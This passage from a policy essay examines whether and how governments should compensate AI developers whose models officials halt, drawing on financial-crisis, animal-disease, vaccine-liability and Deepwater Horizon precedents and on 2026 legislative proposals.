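Baxter reasonably argued that a loan to Lehman's parent company would have been a loan into a run, with every creditor rushing to get out. Ball's extreme case already allows for such a run, but it relies on the assets holding most of their value, and nobody could be sure of that in September 2008. A rescue might therefore have failed or cost the public money. Ball has the better evidence, however, on what motivated officials.

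The AIG loan supports this reading. Within two days of refusing to help Lehman, largely the same officials demanded AIG's shares, on terms that an outside lawyer described as "thin ice". Legal doubts helped lead to the trust that held the shares, but they did not prevent the deal. If officials halting an AI model behave as those officials did in 2008, they will decide what they want first and look for a legal basis afterwards. This inference rests on two loan decisions made by a few people under great pressure. It also concerns officials' authority to act and is little guide to the effect of compensation claims, because nothing suggests that anyone at the time worried about having to pay AIG's shareholders.

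Clearer rules may restrain officials more than liability does. In 2010 Congress confined Section 13(3) lending to broad programmes, required the Treasury Secretary's approval and prohibited loans to insolvent firms. The Federal Reserve (2015) then required each programme to be open to at least five firms and ruled out programmes designed to save failing ones. When the Fed used Section 13(3) again in 2020 and 2023, it lent through programmes open to whole groups of borrowers. This suggests that officials do keep to clear limits, though neither crisis forced them to choose between obeying the law and rescuing another AIG. A statute that defined exactly when officials may halt an AI model might therefore restrain them more than the distant prospect of damages.

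### Paying farmers to report disease

A developer may discover that its model is dangerous well before officials do. Similarly, farmers may notice disease in their animals first, and governments have long paid them for culled herds, partly to encourage them to report it.

Suppose a flock is worth $100,000, and a farmer who sees the first signs of illness could quietly sell it for $60,000. The farmer does better by selling if the government pays half the flock's value after a cull, and better by reporting if it pays 80 per cent. But a farmer who can count on the full $100,000 has less reason to keep the disease out.

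There is little direct evidence. The economists Fred Kuchler and Shannon Hamm (2000) studied about four decades of an American programme against scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep. They found that farmers turned in more infected animals when payments were high relative to market prices. Farmers clearly responded to the money, but the rise in reported cases could mean that they were hiding less disease or that they were doing less to prevent it.

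Payments for bird flu show the second danger. In the American outbreak that began in 2022, more than 60 commercial poultry farms were infected at least twice, and farms could claim for each infection. At the end of 2024 the government began requiring previously infected farms to pass a biosecurity audit before they could be paid again. Britain pays for birds that are healthy when officials decide on a cull but not for sick ones, so a farmer who delays reporting an outbreak loses money as the disease spreads.

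Money is only part of the explanation. Dutch pig farmers and vets told Armin Elbers and colleagues (2010) that people were kept from reporting suspected swine fever by shame, distrust of the government and uncertainty over what would happen after a report. Many farmers also did not recognise the early signs.

The scrapie study is the best reason to think that compensation could affect what AI developers disclose, but it cannot show how large the effect would be. A laboratory can confirm scrapie, while experts may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and a developer would lose far more from a halt than the animals on one farm are worth. The Dutch findings may apply more directly to AI, since a developer that distrusts its regulator could stay silent even if it expected compensation.

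### The vaccine that nobody would insure

After a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a new swine flu in February 1976, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Insurers refused to cover the four manufacturers against injury claims, and the manufacturers would not supply the vaccine without insurance. Congress resolved this in August by making the United States the only defendant in such cases. The government could still recover money from a manufacturer that had been negligent.

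Vaccinations began in October, and more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by 16 December. Officials suspended the programme that day, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later research estimated the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated. The expected epidemic never came. Roughly 4,000 people filed claims, and the government paid tens of millions of dollars.

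The episode is strong evidence that liability can stop firms from acting, because the manufacturers held out until the government took over the risk. It gives little support to the idea that liability makes officials hesitate, since the government went ahead despite accepting unknown costs. However, Congress and the President made that decision, and they feared an epidemic more than lawsuits.

The government's liability in 1976 was also for harm caused by going ahead with vaccination. Each further vaccination could add to the bill, so suspending the programme saved money. A duty to compensate AI developers would have the opposite effect, because each further day of a halt would cost the government more. The 1976 law is therefore a better precedent for insuring harm caused by AI models than for paying developers whose models officials have stopped.

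## Whether halted AI firms should be compensated, and how

Congress could pay halted developers that have no claim in court, much as Denmark's parliament paid its mink farmers without making them prove a legal claim. It could pay for every halt, for none, or only for those that were unlawful or proved unnecessary, and it could set the terms in advance. AI policy writers have argued at length about who should have the power to stop a model but have said very little about who should bear the cost, so the main arguments about compensation come from other fields.

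### Paying nothing

A developer chooses to train a model that might help somebody build a weapon, and it keeps the profit if nothing goes wrong. Nobody has a right to operate a serious hazard, so an order to stop takes nothing the developer was entitled to. Justice Scalia reasoned similarly about a nuclear plant on an earthquake fault. Investors have also known since June 2026 that officials may take a model offline. Anyone who has bought shares since then could insist on a lower price because of that risk, so compensating them after a halt would pay them twice.

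Limited liability strengthens the argument. If a model caused $500 billion of harm and its developer were worth $400 billion, the shareholders could lose no more than $400 billion, and the victims would bear the other $100 billion. The public already bears the risk of losses larger than a developer's worth, and it isn't paid for doing so. If it also compensated firms for halts, it would be paying to prevent the accident as well.

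Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage and strongly agrees with it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The argument concerns harm a model has already done, but if Congress applied the same test to halts, a reckless developer would get nothing, while a careful one would have an argument for payment.

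A rule of never paying leaves developers uncompensated even when officials are wrong about the danger or use it as a pretext. The developer may also not be the source of the danger. In June 2026 officials said they feared what foreign intelligence services would do with Anthropic's models. Similarly, Virginia's cedar owners had not brought the fungus that threatened the orchards. Defenders of the rule can answer that the developer is still the party best able to reduce the risk, whoever might misuse the model. That answer is persuasive when the developer can repair a weak safeguard, but not when the halted model is no more dangerous than others that remain on sale.

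### Paying only for unlawful orders

Compensation is easier to justify when the order was unlawful, because the legislature never decided that the developer should bear the cost. All businesses bear some of the cost of lawful regulation, and officials who stay within their powers are doing what the legislature asked. Compensation also matters more when courts cannot act in time, as in June 2026.

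American courts already apply a similar rule between private parties. Someone who asks for a preliminary injunction must normally put up security, which compensates the other side if it turns out that the judge should not have granted the injunction. The federal government is exempt, but Congress could remove the exemption for AI halts, at least where officials need a judge's order.

However, the lawfulness of an order is a poor guide to who deserves to be paid. The German closure of the Biblis reactors was unlawful partly because the ministry had not given the owner a hearing. If officials halted a truly dangerous model without giving its developer a hearing, the government would have to pay the developer. A court could avoid most of that windfall by compensating only for losses the mistake caused. If a proper hearing would have led to the same order five days later, the developer in the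 60-day example would recover five days of idle computing, or $50 million, instead of $600 million.

A second problem, which has no such remedy, is that if Congress gives officials very broad powers, almost every halt is lawful and the government almost never pays. Congress could therefore save money by writing a vaguer statute.

### Paying for false alarms

If a halted model turns out to have been harmless, its developer has borne a large loss without ever having posed a threat. Many people would think it unfair to leave the developer with that loss, even if officials had good reason to act. The difficulty is that officials could know the model was harmless only in hindsight.

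Suppose officials halt 100 models, each with a 5 per cent chance of causing $20 billion of harm, at a cost of $600 million per model. On average, five would have caused harm.

- Harm prevented: 5 × $20 billion = $100 billion
- Cost of the halts: 100 × $600 million = $60 billion
- Compensation for the 95 false alarms: 95 × $600 million = $57 billion

All of these halts were worth ordering, yet the government has to pay for 95 of them. An agency with that record would probably look incompetent to voters and might start hesitating to order more.

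Under German police law, courts judge whether an order was lawful by what officials could reasonably believe at the time, but they decide who bears the cost by what later proved true. In a 1992 case about calves that officials suspected of having received banned hormones, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that an owner can claim compensation if the suspicion was unfounded and the owner was not responsible for it. Under such a rule, payment does not imply that anyone did wrong. There would still be room to argue over how the rule applies to Fable 5, because the jailbreak that alarmed officials was real, even if Anthropic was right that it revealed nothing new.

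It is also harder to prove that a model was safe than that a calf was, since the absence of harm while a model is switched off is not evidence that it was safe. Developers would seldom be paid if they had to prove their models safe, but often would be if the government had to prove the danger. It might be more workable to ask only whether the model could do anything harmful that models already on the market could not. Independent evaluators can test that, and Anthropic tried to answer it in June by running the same tasks on weaker models.

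### Paying the net loss every time

Under the most generous rule, the government would pay the developer's losses from the halt, minus whatever it saved or earned elsewhere during that time. Justice Black's principle in *Armstrong* supports this rule, because a halt protects everybody but a handful of companies bear nearly all of the cost, and some of them may have followed every regulation that applied. Nobody would have to decide whether the officials or the developer had been right about the danger.

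But full payment can encourage developers to build too much and spend too little on safety, as the economic models of takings predict. The public would also pay for halts while getting no share of the profit when officials let a risky model run and nothing goes wrong. It is also unclear how far compensation should extend. Legion LegalTech lost working time in June 2026 through no fault of its own, and Denmark compensated businesses that depended on mink farming.

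Supporters of paying every time could respond to the safety objection by paying careless developers less. That would help, but somebody would then have to decide how dangerous the model was and what its developer should have done about it, so the rule would lose much of its simplicity. The argument for paying every time also seems stronger for start-ups than for very large AI companies, which need the protection less.

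### Fixing the terms in advance

A statute could instead set the compensation the government would owe for a halt before any emergency occurs. Developers and their lenders could plan for it, and officials would know how much each extra day would cost. The European "no creditor worse off" rule does this for failing banks by fixing the valuation method in advance.

Musser, an AI policy writer, has recommended something close to this for rules that force developers to disclose trade secrets. Musser argues that AI regulations should include a way to claim compensation, partly because an appeals court struck down Massachusetts's tobacco disclosure law for lacking one. In *Monsanto*, by contrast, the Supreme Court accepted a statute that sent such claims to arbitration first.

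*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, argues that governments should build up their ability to regulate AI before they need it, with taxpayers bearing the cost and companies facing only negligible burdens. The paper does not discuss paying halted firms, but terms of payment would fit naturally into such preparation, since Congress is unlikely to write careful terms in the middle of a crisis.

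The main danger is that the companies with the most at stake would help write the terms. Only a few firms train the most capable models, and they can all afford lobbyists. The terms could also become outdated quickly as the cost of computing changes. Congress could reduce this problem by setting a formula instead of a fixed sum, and by making the scheme expire unless Congress renews it. Lobbying is harder to address, although companies can also lobby for a generous settlement after a halt, when the public is paying less attention to the details.

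### When one firm's accident stops the others

All these rules assume that either the developer or the taxpayer bears the loss. The government could also try to make whoever caused the emergency pay for that loss, as American officials did in 2010.

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill. In late May Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to most deepwater drilling, including work on 33 exploratory wells. Most of the companies affected had nothing to do with the accident.

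Several firms that served the rigs sued, and on 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium because Salazar had not adequately explained why the failure of one rig showed that the others were dangerous. The ruling did little to help the companies, because Salazar issued a revised moratorium in July. He lifted it in October, seven weeks early, but officials did not approve the first new deepwater permit until the end of February 2011. The government later extended many of the affected leases by a year, which restored some of the time the oil companies had lost but gave them no money.

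Salazar had told senators that BP should pay the workers whom the moratorium put out of work. In June BP agreed to provide $100 million for idled rig workers, separately from a $20 billion fund for claims over the spill, but presented the payment as voluntary. Far fewer workers applied than expected, partly because rig owners had kept most of their crews on the payroll. The $100 million fund did not compensate the rig owners.

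BP's 2012 settlement with businesses left out losses from the moratorium. Companies that had lost work sued BP separately under the Oil Pollution Act, which makes polluters pay for profits others lose because of damage to property or natural resources. In March 2016 Judge Carl Barbier ruled against them in a group of test cases. He reasoned that the government's decision had caused their losses, and that the government had acted because of the risk of accidents at other wells, not because of the oil BP had spilled.

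Suppose one AI developer loses control of a model and officials halt the five largest AI companies for 60 days. If the other four each lose $600 million in idle computing and the developer responsible is liable for those losses, it would owe them $2.4 billion. Barbier's ruling suggests that Congress would have to create that liability expressly, because courts may treat the halt as a separate cause of the losses.

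It is not obvious that Congress should make the developer compensate the halted companies. It is fair for the developer to pay for its own carelessness, but it would not control how many companies officials stopped or for how long. Officials who could make a private company pay would have little reason to keep a halt narrow. A developer facing that liability might also be slower to report that it had lost control of a model. And BP could afford to pay, but a smaller AI company may not be able to.

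### What current proposals provide

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90. The developer would get a quick hearing where the government would have to prove its case, and officials would have to lift the order once the danger had passed. The commentary covers these protections in detail but does not mention compensation.

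If the bill became law without a payment clause, developers could still bring takings claims, but most would probably fail. One of the bill's protections for developers could even weaken their claims. According to the same commentary, the bill would bar any other federal official, including the President, from restricting a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. Under *Darby*, an official who ignores an explicit prohibition usually does not commit a taking. If the wrong agency halted a developer, the developer might therefore have an excellent case for an injunction but no claim for money. Congress could close this gap by adding a sentence that makes the government liable for such orders.

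Under the bill, obeying an order could cost a developer more than the fines for defying it. PolicyRisk reports civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Over 60 days, a single continuing violation would cost up to $600 million, while obeying would cost the developer in the earlier example $1.5 billion in lost market value. The threat of prison for wilful violations would deter most executives from disobeying, but partial compensation would also reduce the temptation.

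Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and that no other agency could suspend one. Critics said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the draft's main provisions and mentions no payment to halted developers. Requiring a judge's approval partly substitutes for compensation, since it should prevent some unjustified halts. But the government does not have to post security for an injunction, so a developer that lost at first and won later would still bear the cost of the delay.

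The five principles in Amodei's November essay do not include compensation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's statement that the government should be able to block both releases and internal training. In the same passage, Amodei asks for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary decisions, but not for compensation. The summary of Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also proposes safeguards against misuse of the power to block models and does not mention compensation.

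Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. That is about as long as the hypothetical halt, but the case for compensation is much weaker because every frontier developer would face the same rule and could plan for it. The proposal also would not stop a developer from selling the model in the meantime.

Anthropic has voluntarily delayed its next model by six weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial". Lifland estimates that delaying the training run while other research continues would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. If that is roughly right, a halt that stops one training run may set a developer back by much less time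 than the halt lasts, and a court or agency calculating the developer's loss should take this into account.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published more restrictive proposals. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers four options, ranging from a temporary pause on improving models to a legal limit on how much risk each company may create. None includes payment to the companies. However, the paper suggests enforcing the pause by making companies use all their computing power for inference (running finished models for customers). Developers would still earn money from their machines, so the halt would cost them less.

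Two other American proposals could lead to physical takings. The Center for AI Policy's model bill of 2024 would have let the President seize model weights in an emergency. Mowshowitz's section-by-section summary of its main provisions in *RTFB* lists no compensation. Green-Lowe wrote in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill's emergency powers would lapse after two months without the President's approval. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would leave open nationalisation as a way of managing superintelligence, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. If officials took over a company's weights or data centres under either plan, the Takings Clause might require compensation even if the statute did not mention it.

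Lifland and colleagues want American limits to develop into an international agreement. A worldwide halt would cost each developer less, but the question of compensation would remain. When the United States ended American companies' lawsuits against Iran as part of the 1981 deal that freed the hostages, the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*. It added that companies could seek compensation in the Court of Claims if they thought the deal had taken their property. A developer halted under an agreement with China could presumably do the same, though it would still have to show that the halt was a taking.

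### How a payment scheme could work

The cheapest scheme for taxpayers would be for Congress to require a licence to train very large models and make each licence holder waive any claim over a halt. Musser notes that some scholars think licence conditions are unconstitutional when they make a company surrender property rights. The Supreme Court narrowed *Monsanto* in the raisin case, where it held that selling raisins, unlike selling hazardous pesticides, is not a special benefit that the government can trade for a farmer's property. A model that could help somebody make a weapon seems more like a hazardous pesticide, but a waiver covering every possible halt would still be risky. A safer waiver would cover only halts that are based on a real danger and last no more than a set time. Neither waiver would bind cloud companies or lenders that had not signed it.

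If Congress decided to pay, it could send disputes over the amount to arbitration. Under the pesticide law at issue in *Monsanto*, a company that relies on a competitor's data must offer to pay for it, and either side can demand binding arbitration if they cannot agree. Arbitrators could examine a developer's trade secrets in private and would probably work faster than a court. But a pesticide company pays for data it uses, whereas nobody buys anything when officials halt a model. Arbitrators would have to estimate the value of a product that may never have been on sale, so the statute should give them a formula.

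Under one fairly simple formula, the government would pay for idle computers and staff but not for lost profit. Federal construction contracts already have a similar standard clause, under which a builder recovers its extra costs but no profit if an agency suspends the work for an unreasonable time. Invoices and payrolls are easier to check than forecasts of what a new model would have earned. The developer should also have to look for other uses for its machines, since otherwise the government would be paying it to leave them idle. The formula works less well for a small firm whose main loss is its lead over competitors.

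The industry could pay for compensation through a shared fund. If a halt costing $600 million happened once every three years on average, five large developers could cover it by paying in $40 million a year each. This would be somewhat fair, because rivals often gain customers when officials halt one company. It would also give each contributor a reason to press the others to be careful. But five companies are a very small insurance pool. If officials halted all of them together, the fund would do little more than return each company's own money. The fund might also need public money if a large halt came before the companies had paid in enough.

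A cap combined with a time limit would control the cost more directly. The government might pay nothing for the first 14 days, which would give officials time to test the model, and then pay idle costs up to $250 million. Suppose the developer in the 60-day example finds other work for some of its machines after ten days, which cuts its idle costs from $10 million to $6 million a day. The two formulas would pay:

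| Length of halt | All idle costs | Idle costs after 14 days, up to $250 million |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days | $148 million | $24 million |
| 60 days | $400 million | $250 million |
| 135 days | $850 million | $250 million |

The 18-day halt is as long as the one in June 2026, and a provisional order followed by a final order under the FRONTIER Act would last 135 days. Neither formula would cover the fall in the market value of the developer's model, which was $1.5 billion for the 60-day halt.

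The capped version is much cheaper, but a halt of up to two weeks costs the government nothing, which might tempt officials to order short halts on weak evidence. After payments reach the cap on day 56, the government also pays nothing more to keep the model offline. Congress could correct the second problem by making the order lapse when payments reach the cap, unless officials produce fresh evidence of danger and the cap starts again.
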